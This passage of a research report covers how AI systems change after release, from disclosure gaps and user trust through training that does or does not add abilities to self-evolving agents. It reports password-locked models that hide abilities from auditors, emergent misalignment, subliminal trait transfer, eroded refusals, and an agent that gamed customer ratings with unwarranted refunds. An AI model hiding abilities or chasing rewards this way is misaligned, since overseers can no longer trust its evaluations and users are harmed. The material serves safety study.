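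| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 of 13 developers | Wan and colleagues |
| How to pause or stop the agent | 20 of 30 agents | Staufer and colleagues |
| A detailed record of the agent's actions and reasoning | 10 of 30 agents | Staufer and colleagues |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 of 30 agents | Staufer and colleagues |
| Tests by outsiders | 3 of 30 agents | Staufer and colleagues |

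An empty field means that the researchers found nothing public, though the company may still have tested its agent. They asked all the companies for corrections, but only four gave substantive replies. A filled field may also contain little, since the average entry is 14 words long. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, and several of its entries refer to Anthropic's report on the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5. Tests of a model alone don't cover the tools, memory and permissions of the agent around it.

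The agent index records the month of each agent's latest update, but it has no field for whether customers get advance notice of a change or can stay on the old version. An operator who wants a fixed reference version would need this information.

### Programmers and code they didn't write

Even full disclosure depends on the developer's staff understanding what they built. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin tested whether programmers still understand code they produce with AI help. They had 52 mostly junior programmers complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, a fairly large difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need when a system misbehaves.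 The assistant didn't save a statistically significant amount of time.

Participants who asked the assistant to explain things scored better than those who had it do all the work. But participants chose how to use it, so the difference may be because more interested programmers asked more questions.

An experiment with programming students supports the same conclusion. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who used AI with 26 who didn't. Immediately after the session, 85% of those without AI could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, against 48% of those with it. Two days later the figures were 65% and 45%, a gap that could be due to chance in groups of this size. The difference in complete failures to recall was much clearer, at 4% without AI and 41% with it. AI did save time on at least one task, which took an average of 5.9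 minutes with it and 11.4 without.

Recalling a line is a crude measure of understanding, and both experiments used short exercises. A professional who maintains a program for years has many more chances to learn how it works. A more informative test would be to plant a fault in a program that a team has built with AI and measure how long the team takes to find it.

Surveys can reach working professionals but rely on their own judgement of what they understand. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of practitioners named reduced understanding of generated code as a challenge, and the same share named loss of skill. Yet 44.5% mostly or completely trusted AI-generated code that nobody had modified. Of 20 people interviewed, 19 said they built up an understanding before handing unfamiliar work to AI, and 15 of them did so by asking AI for explanations. The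 paper acknowledges that such answers don't establish a measurable change in ability. People who have stopped understanding their code may not notice, and others may worry about a loss of skill that hasn't happened.

### Judging a system by a few answers

An operator who can't learn how a system works can still try it out and generalise from a few results. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise in this way. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. Each participant did this 15 times. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

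For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate, but the revisions they did make were fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed someone's mind and one that didn't, a small language model trained on the judgements identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the answer had been correct. The small model also predicted more revisions after wrong answers than after right ones.

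These guesses matter because people decide from them what to use a system for. Vafa and colleagues write a model's performance in use as

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

Here $t$ is 1 if model $f$ answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of uses that people devote to that question, given what they have seen of the model. An ordinary benchmark keeps these shares fixed, but when people choose them, a more capable model can perform worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and people realise this and use it for nothing else, so it gets everything right. A second model can also do arithmetic, as well as advanced calculus, but not basic calculus. People who see it solve an advanced problem will probably trust it with all three. If they ask equal numbers of each, a third of its answers will be wrong.

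Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by comparing eight models with the beliefs people would probably have formed about them. For users who rely on a model whenever they are at least 50% confident in it, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 against 0.466 for the weakest model. For cautious users who require 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379. They conclude that large models can make people overconfident where mistakes have serious consequences.

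That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at the 99% level and the comparison used only 500 sampled pairs of questions. The beliefs also came from the small language model's predictions, not from actual users' choices. At this level, the score mostly reflects how much people would doubt the wrong answers. The results therefore suggest that people would be roughly 60% confident in wrong answers from any of these models, which is a more useful finding than the ranking.

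The models date from 2023 or earlier, and people may have learned more since then about where language models fail. Participants also saw only one answer before revising, while a regular user sees hundreds. An assessor like the one Zhou and colleagues trained to predict success from a question's difficulty could replace some of this guesswork, though few operators have one.

### Updates that make the team worse

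Regular users do learn when to distrust a system, but an update can make that knowledge obsolete. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). They measured how compatible a new version $h_2$ is with the old one, $h_1$:

$$C(h_1, h_2) = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that } h_1 \text{ gets right}}$$

Suppose the old version gets 80 of 100 cases right, and its users have learned to recognise the other 20 and handle them correctly themselves. Together they make no mistakes. The new version gets 85 right, but its 15 errors include 10 cases that the old one got right. It therefore keeps 70 of the old version's 80 correct answers, which gives a compatibility of 0.875. If the users still trust it in the same 80 cases, the team now makes 10 mistakes, although the program's accuracy has risen by five percentage points.

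In the experiment, online workers played a game in which a program recommended whether to reject an object as faulty. They could accept its advice or work out the answer themselves, and through practice they learned which kinds of object the program got wrong. Partway through, the researchers replaced the program with a more accurate version. Workers then did better if the new version made no new kinds of error, but worse than before if it did, even though it was more accurate.

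Bansal and colleagues also found that retraining on more data often introduced new errors in programs for predicting reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. Developers can reduce this by penalising new errors during training, though this usually lowers accuracy somewhat. The game was much simpler than a doctor's or programmer's work, and the programs were classifiers with one right answer per case, not language-model agents. But the same reasoning applies to any system whose users have learned its weak points. A supplier who announces only that a new version is better on average doesn't tell those users where it has become worse, which is what they most need to know. If the supplier announces nothing, an operator may mistake the new errors for behaviour the system has learned in use. Outsiders can test whether a model has changed, but an operator has to suspect a change before running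 such a test.

### Misread settings

Sometimes the system hasn't changed, and the user has misunderstood what it has permission to do. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reported that in September 2026 Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard belonging to the technology reviewer Matt Robb, and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb later realised that he had chosen "Always" when the agent asked for permission, thinking that it would still ask him before accepting an offer. Meta said that the agent hadn't breached its privacy controls, but promised to make the prompt clearer.

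This second-hand report of one user's experience shows how a misread permission can look like a newly acquired habit, but not how common such mistakes are. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) note in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that control systems containing AI can be dangerous even when every component behaves exactly as intended. Searching Muse for a broken part would probably have missed Robb's misunderstanding of the permission prompt.

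Sarter, Woods and Billings described the same problem decades earlier in *Automation Surprises* (1997), a review of how people work with automated equipment, especially in aircraft cockpits. An aircraft's automation has many modes, and the same input can have different effects in each. The automation can also switch modes without a new command from the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude. A pilot who has lost track of the mode will see the aircraft do something unexpected and may not know why, or what it will do next.

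The crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992 probably began with such a confusion. Investigators couldn't establish the cause with certainty, but thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. In the active mode, the same digits set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, which was far too steep.

Experience alone doesn't prevent these surprises. In a 1994 study, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 737-300. The pilots handled routine tasks well, but many had gaps in their understanding of the automation, which showed up mainly in unusual situations when time was short. Years of normal flights would not have revealed these gaps to the pilots or their airline. An operator who has used an agent without trouble for months could have similar gaps without knowing it.

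These cockpit systems followed rules that engineers had written, and pilots trained for months to use them. Drivers get far less instruction, and some of their beliefs may come from a product's name. For *What's in a name?*, a 2019 study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems and told them only the systems' names. For Tesla's "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33% thought so for any other name, although all five systems required the driver to supervise them.

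In 2022 the institute surveyed about 600 regular users of three such systems, none of which could safely drive without supervision. Of those with General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, as did 42% of those with Autopilot and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The differences may not come from the systems, because different people buy these cars. People may also feel comfortable doing this without believing that the car can drive itself. A survey can't show what they do on the road. Some who said they were comfortable may watch the traffic closely, while others who know they should supervise the car may still look at their phones.

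## Experiments that separate existing abilities from newly trained ones

Suppose a company fine-tunes a support agent on old customer tickets, and the agent starts writing database queries, which it never did before. The company has ruled out a misread setting and an unannounced update. The agent may have learned to write queries from the tickets, or it may already have been able to, and the training only made it more likely to try. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so the company can't tell which is true by watching the agent now.

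Experimenters separate existing abilities from newly trained ones by controlling the model's starting point. Some keep a copy of the model from before training and give both versions the same problems. Others take a model with a known ability, hide that ability, and see what brings it back. Most experiments use small language models, with problems in mathematics or programming because a program can check the answers.

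### Counting attempts

One attempt is a poor test of what the earlier version could do, because a language model picks its words partly at random. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries. If training raised its success rate on a single try to 87%, it would seem to have gained an ability. But anyone willing to check a hundred answers could already have got the same result from the old version.

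Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers collect $n$ answers to a problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the correct ones, $c$. The usual estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. If 2 of 10 answers are correct and $k$ is 3, then 56 of the 120 possible selections contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is $1 - 56/120$, or about 53%. Putting 2/10 into the first formula would give 49%, and this shortcut underestimates the true value on average.

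Researchers then average over many problems, which can make very different models look the same on pass@1. A model with a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems has a pass@1 of 2%, and so does a model that always solves two of them and never the rest. With 100 attempts per problem, the first model solves about 87 problems, while the second still solves two. Pass@k at a large $k$ therefore measures how many different problems a model can solve, and training can lower it while raising pass@1.

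The 3/n bound on the failure rate after a clean test record also applies to the success rate after n straight failures. If a model fails a problem 256 times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Pass@k varies only the number of attempts, so it can also miss an ability that a better prompt would bring out.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds when a program checks the answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after such training. The models included Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but the originals overtook them when both had tens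 or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32-billion-weight model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts.

With so many attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The original model had solved 25 of these, 24 with sound reasoning at least once, and the trained model had also solved 25, 23 with sound reasoning at least once. In a 30-problem mathematics competition, the original solved 23 problems and the trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, which are very hard to solve by luck, the trained version solved 20, and the original had solved all but one of these. The researchers concluded that this training makes existing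 reasoning more reliable but adds no new kind of reasoning.

Liu and colleagues argued the opposite in the same year with ProRL, a method that trains for much longer and periodically resets the model's point of comparison so that it keeps exploring. They reported gains on puzzles that the original model could not solve. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with the ProRL paper, then compared a ProRL model with its original, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights, on 3,404 questions, mostly allowing 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question. Both models solved 2,388 questions and neither solved 793. The ProRL model alone solved another 48, and the original alone solved 175.

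Some of the 48 gains may be due to chance, since a model that rarely solves a question may solve it in one run of the test and not in the next. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain why losses were more than three times as common. On three types of puzzle, an earlier ProRL model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tried. Liu and colleagues therefore seem to be right about some tasks, but Yue and colleagues are right that losses outnumber gains overall.

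The clearest evidence of a new ability comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots, into a programming language that no model had seen, and wrote new puzzles for it. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. By the 3/n bound, its average success rate was below about 1 in 4,300.

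Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because there were no successes to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. Progress stalled again, with complete solutions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts, but the model's programs were closer to working. When the researchers returned to rewarding only complete solutions, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 training steps, then improved suddenly and eventually solved every test puzzle. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that mixing in easier examples overcame a similar problem on a path-finding task. Yue and colleagues studied training with all-or-nothing rewards, so they would not have seen gains that depend on partial credit.

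### What the 2026 papers add

Chen, Zheng and colleagues offer an explanation of why training can add abilities and still lower pass@k in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). During training, the model often makes eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate pass@256 is already practically 100%. More training on that problem can't widen the range of problems the model solves, but it still makes the model use its preferred solutions more and others less.

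Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 rounds on about 7,500 problems. Between rounds 5 and 20, its average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but more went from solvable to unsolvable. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model failed in all eight attempts, which steers it away from its wrong answers, pass@256 rose above the original model's on the harder tests.

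This is good evidence that the usual training method causes much of the loss. The evidence for new abilities is weaker, because the original model's success rate on a supposedly unsolvable problem could have been as high as 1.2%. The best gain, on the AIME 2025 competition, was also only three more problems out of 30. Chen and colleagues also point out that some early gains come from the model learning to present its answer in the expected form. When they accepted any result that a response had marked as an answer, the original model's scores rose on every test.

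Two other 2026 results are less informative than they look. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the familiar crossover in Qwen3-14B, whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Losing one problem out of 30 would produce a fall of that size. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent's best score in two attempts beat the original's best score in 16, and treats this as evidence of new abilities. But in the experiments of Yue and colleagues, the original models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to match the trained models, so 16 may be too few.

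The table compares the main results. Each pair of figures gives the model's result before training, then after it.

| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, competition mathematics | 10.2% → 28.3% | 69.1% → 63.9% (256 attempts) | Yue and colleagues |
| ProRL, leg-counting puzzles | 4% → 28% | 40% → 30% (1,024 attempts) | Wu and colleagues |
| ProRL, hard graph colouring | 12% → 96% | 100% → 100% (2,048 attempts) | Wu and colleagues |
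| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025, training mostly on unsolved problems | 7.4% → 9.9% | 53.3% → 63.3% (256 attempts) | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B, Manufactoria puzzles | 0% → nearly 100% | 0% → 100% (128 attempts) | Sun and colleagues |

The original model could already solve every one of these graph-colouring problems given enough tries. An owner who saw only the single-attempt success rate rise from 12% to 96% after training would naturally but wrongly think that the model had just learned to colour graphs.

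Training a model on answers from another source is more likely to add new abilities than training it on its own attempts. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the written reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 outperformed the original model at every number of attempts. Wu and colleagues separately applied two kinds of training to the same model, using the same data. Its pass@256 on Minerva rose from 63.2% to 66.9% with fine-tuning on solutions, but fell to 55.2% with reinforcement learning. An owner who knows only which kind of training a system had therefore has a useful clue to whether its abilities are new.

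### When an ability counts as new

Part of the dispute is about definitions. As Wu and colleagues note, a language model normally gives every possible text a probability above zero, so in a strict sense the original model can produce any solution. Training changes how often it produces each one.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that a large enough change in how often a model succeeds at a task amounts to a new ability. Suppose a task has five steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time. It completes the task in $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%, of attempts. If training on single steps raises each rate to 70%, the model completes the task $0.7^5$, or about 17%, of the time, without having practised the whole task. The researchers trained models on single operations in four algebraic systems, then tested them on problems of two to five operations.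 The product of the success rates on the separate steps predicted success on the whole problem well, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96.

Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the model gets. At 0.24% per attempt, the untrained model has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 tries and a 91% chance in 1,000. Wang and colleagues treat any success rate below about 2.3% as a lack of the ability, so a model that succeeds 2% of the time would count as unable to do the task, although it would probably succeed within a hundred tries. A rise from 0.24% to 17% is effectively a new ability for a programmer who uses the first answer. For a developer worried about misuse, however, the untrained model already had the ability, because an attacker can run thousands of attempts automatically.

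Researchers have also tested whether training can teach a model to combine skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports that Yuan and colleagues taught models separate functions such as $f$ and $g$, withheld the combination $f(g(x))$, and found that reinforcement learning could then teach it. *Select and Improve* (2026) found instead that models that knew only the separate skills didn't improve, while models that had seen some two-part problems learned to solve longer chains. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that practising single skills does not reliably help with combined tasks.

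*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that the effect of reinforcement learning depended on what the models had learned beforehand. Models that had first learned the component skills gained an advantage over their original versions that persisted at 512 attempts. Models that had first trained directly on the combined task only became more reliable, and their original versions caught up when given enough attempts. Most of these experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can build new combinations from skills the model already has, but their results conflict on whether the model must first have seen some example of combining skills. A missing ability is therefore a weaker safeguard for an owner if the system already has all the component skills.

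### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Comparing a further-trained model with the original can't prove that the original lacked an ability. Experiments with a hidden ability avoid this problem because the researchers know in advance whether the original had it.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) used artificial tasks to study fine-tuning and found that it rarely changed a model's underlying abilities. It usually added a minimal change on top of them, which they called a wrapper, that made the abilities look different or absent. When they trained the model further on a task that needed a wrapped ability, the ability came back after a few steps.

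About six months later, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues hid abilities in models with about 7 billion weights (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024). They trained each model to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Unlocking one subject usually unlocked others, even when they had different passwords. When the researchers trained the locked models on the weak model's poor answers, performance still rose slightly on two of four tasks.

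Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to mark answers. In the same experiments, it recovered most of the models' ability to write programs and criticise code. It did poorly in mathematics when a model was imitating a very weak one, because the model then produced almost no right answers to reward. An auditor who used only reinforcement learning could have wrongly concluded that these models were bad at mathematics.

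The amount of training needed to bring out an ability is therefore useful evidence of whether the model already had it, mainly when that amount is small. One example can't teach a model to program, so a model that programs well after one example almost certainly could do so before. Needing a lot of training is much weaker evidence that the ability is new. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained very small models that had the lock from the start. These needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had acquired the lock through fine-tuning, although all of them already had the ability.

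Real hidden abilities may be harder to find than these. The researchers had usually trained the strong behaviour specially before locking it, which probably made it easier to bring back. They also did not try to protect the lock against fine-tuning, which a developer who wanted to deceive an auditor might do.

Only some later experiments support the idea of a wrapper. The MIT weight edit that stopped a small model from looping fits the idea well, since a tiny change greatly improved performance. The Manufactoria training is harder to explain this way, because the ability took hundreds of steps and a special reward to appear. Studies that look inside models before and after reinforcement learning also disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed a model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors, while *Mechanistically Interpreting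 the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features that seem to appear only after training. One of the 13 responds to a stock phrase that introduces the final answer, which could be a new way of presenting answers more than a new ability.

### Side effects of training

Training can also change behaviour it was not meant to affect. These changes are hard to trace because the data that cause them seem unrelated to the behaviour.

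Betley and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) fine-tuned models on a narrow task, writing insecure code, and some of the models then behaved badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The models had acquired a tendency to give malicious advice without being asked, but not necessarily a new capability, since a model trained on a large part of the internet can usually write such advice if someone asks it to play a villain.

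Even this tendency may depend partly on the original model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect is broad but uneven, with a model going wrong on some questions and not others. They could predict this pattern from the model's internal activations on the questions before the narrow training. Different models fine-tuned on the same flawed data may therefore develop different faults. The researchers also varied the learning schedule for one narrow task, but found no strong example of a version that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

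Someone who inspected the insecure code training data could notice that something was wrong with it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an effect, which they called subliminal learning, where the training data shows no such sign. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they told one model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982", and then fine-tuned another model on the numbers alone. The second model sometimes took on the trait and brought up cats in its answers. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B.

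A company that searched these data for cats would find no mention of them. Developers often train models on text from other models, so a trait could spread this way without anyone choosing it. Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights instead of the whole network. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains the results with its models.

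The loss of refusals is the side effect most likely to concern an ordinary owner. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) examined customers' fine-tuning of Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even common, harmless data sets weakened the models' safety training, though less than harmful data did. The wrapper that Jain and colleagues described could plausibly explain this. If refusing is a thin layer over abilities that remain, training on an unrelated task can unintentionally weaken that layer.

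Greenblatt and colleagues caution that in such cases it isn't always clear whether fine-tuning has uncovered a hidden ability or restored one that had been removed. Either way, the company with the support agent can protect itself by repeating the developer's refusal tests after every round of fine-tuning.

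## Laboratory experiments on systems that learn in use

A company that fine-tunes its own support agent knows when to repeat the refusal tests because it starts each round of training, but an agent that learns in use can change between any two tasks without anyone starting training. Most experiments on such agents measure only how much their work improves, though a few also measure other changes in their behaviour.

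### Five ways a released system can change itself

An agent can change its memory, stored skills, tools, workflow or weights, and the cycle is similar in each case. The agent attempts a task and gets feedback, such as a test result, a user's rating or another model's assessment. An update procedure then uses the attempt and the feedback to make a lasting change that affects later tasks.

An agent with memory writes a note about what happened in a task. When a similar task comes up, a search program finds the note and adds it to the prompt. A stored skill is more general than a note. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a second language model reads the records of an agent's failed tasks and writes rules from them. In one simulated office job, a rule from day 2 required the agent to back up any file before changing it. On day 19 the agent followed this rule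 and passed a check that the same model had failed without it.

An agent can also write a small program, for example to unpack archives, and save it as a tool. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, explain that notes and skills change what an agent knows, while tools change what it can do.

An agent's workflow is the order of its steps, including how many attempts it makes and what checks them. The Darwin-Gödel Machine, a coding agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, revises its workflow by rewriting its own code. It tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps the best in an archive. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Darwin-Gödel Machine evolves by rewriting its own code* reports that the agent's success rate on one benchmark rose from 20% to 50%, and that a two-week run cost about $22,000. Researchers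 at Meta and several universities have since built "hyperagents", which also rewrite the part of the code that produces new versions, as The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports.

MetaClaw can also update weights. It collects the agent's recent attempts, scores them with another model and uses reinforcement learning to train a small set of extra weights. Installing these briefly interrupts the agent, so MetaClaw trains only when the user seems to be away: during set sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or when the user's Google Calendar shows a meeting. The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings* points out that users mostly won't notice any of this.

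| What changes | How long the change lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Until someone deletes or overwrites the note | Delete the note |
| Stored skills | Until someone removes the rule; MetaClaw itself only adds rules | Delete or edit the rule |
| Tools | As long as the program stays in the agent's collection | Delete it and check what else uses it |
| Workflow | Until the next revision | Restore an earlier version, if the system kept one |
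| Weights | Indefinitely, though later training may weaken it | Restore a saved copy, which also removes everything learned since |

When an agent learns through both text and weights, deleting a harmful rule from the text may not remove the behaviour it caused. Xia and colleagues think that their model eventually absorbed rules from its skill library into its weights, so a rule might have kept affecting the model's behaviour after it was deleted from the library.

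### What the agents gained

Xia and colleagues tested MetaClaw on 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays. In the 30-day part, the model Kimi-K2.5 scored 21.4% without learning, 28.3% with stored skills, and 40.6% with both skills and weight updates. The stronger GPT-5.2 scored only slightly higher without learning, at 41.1%. On tasks that required a completely correct file, Kimi-K2.5 scored 2.0% with skills alone and 16.5% with both.

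As training shifted the model towards working with files, its score on multiple-choice questions fell slightly. The researchers wrote the tasks themselves and caution that the size of the gains may not carry over to real work. They measured correct answers and finished files, but not whether the updated model still refused harmful requests.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let a model direct its own training. In their system, SEAL, the model reads new material and writes a "self-edit", which contains training data or instructions for training. A program then uses the self-edit to fine-tune the model. Reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that lead to better answers, so the model learns to write more useful ones.

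In the best-known experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion weights had to solve visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, which require working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Its self-edits specified how to vary the example grids, such as by rotating them, and how fast and how long to train. Without weight updates, the model solved none of the puzzles. Self-edits succeeded 20% of the time before the reinforcement learning and 72.5% of the time afterwards.

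The test set had only eight puzzles. Zweiger and colleagues had chosen them because the model could solve them after training with the best settings that people had found, so a success rate of 100% was possible. They tried five self-edits per puzzle, so 72.5% means that 29 of 40 self-edits led to a correct answer. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to choose good training settings for puzzles it was already known to be able to solve with the right training, but not that it could teach itself to solve 70% of ARC puzzles.

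In their other experiment, a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions about short texts that it could no longer see. It answered 32.7% correctly before any training on the texts, 33.5% after training on a text alone, and 47.0% after training on the text and a list of its implications that the model had written. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) reports that this model and other early Qwen models often failed to write usable self-edits in a setup that left more of the choices to the model.

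### Catastrophic forgetting

Zweiger and colleagues also had the model learn one text after another, and its answers about the earlier texts gradually got worse. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. It happens because the same weights serve many purposes. Suppose $L_{\text{new}}$ measures a model's errors on a new task and $L_{\text{old}}$ its errors on an old one. A small training step on the new task changes the weights by $-\eta \nabla L_{\text{new}}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and the errors on the old task then change by about

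$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

If the two tasks pull the weights in similar directions, the product is positive and the model improves at both. If the directions are opposite, the product is negative and errors on the old task increase. The training procedure measures only $L_{\text{new}}$, so it doesn't detect this increase.

Refusing harmful requests is also a learned behaviour that depends on these weights. If an agent trains itself on programming tasks, nothing in its data rewards refusals, and a training step that improves its programs may weaken its refusals. Fine-tuning by developers can weaken refusals in much the same way, but developers choose the data and can add examples of refusals.

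Researchers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data, or by removing the part of each training step that would disturb earlier tasks. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, notes that the second method's guarantee holds only under idealised conditions and with unlimited memory.

### Misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they learn. They called harmful changes "misevolution" when these resulted from an agent's own learning, without anyone deliberately giving it bad examples. They looked for these changes in weights, memory, tools and workflows.

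The experiments on learning through changes to a model's weights used models from three self-training methods. In Absolute-Zero, one model (a Qwen2.5 with 7 or 14 billion weights) invents programming tasks and solves them. AgentGen trains a Llama model with 70 billion weights on planning tasks in generated environments. SEAgent, which operates a computer, practises on tasks similar to those it recently failed. All the Absolute-Zero and AgentGen models became less safe on standard test sets, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually over 200 training steps of Absolute-Zero.

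Some of the Absolute-Zero models were base models, which normally have little safety training to forget. The results for SEAgent are therefore better evidence of forgetting. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites at first, but after training itself it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

The largest coding model in the study, Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion weights, became less safe without any change in its weights. It spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and summarising its strategies. The researchers then put these summaries in its prompt and asked it to write malicious code. It refused 54.4% of the requests, compared with 99.4% before. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and in the remaining cases, about a quarter, the model neither refused nor did what was asked. Because the comparison was with an empty memory,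 any long text about getting code to work could have caused part of the effect, whatever lessons it contained.

In a further memory test, the researchers wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, a shortcut had earned good feedback. One medical agent, which had done well by reassuring people, advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Seven leading models took such harmful shortcuts in 71.8% of cases on average, and never without memory. GPT-5 took them least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often. The histories were written to mislead, so the figure shows how easily memory can misdirect a model but doesn't estimate how often this will happen in ordinary use.

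A simulation of 100 customer-service conversations shows how this could begin without such a history. The researchers gave the agent ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had shortly before granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

The workflow test used AFlow, a program that searches for the sequence of steps with the best results. After 20 rounds on programming tasks, the winning workflow had the model write three answers independently, then combined them or picked the best. The selection step in this seemingly harmless workflow tended to pick detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a malicious request was often the most dangerous.

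The table gives the results before learning, after learning, and with a simple remedy. For memory, the remedy was an instruction to treat past experience as a reference, not a rule. For the workflow, it was an instruction to consider safety when selecting an answer.

| Part that changed | Measure | Before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Refusals of malicious requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
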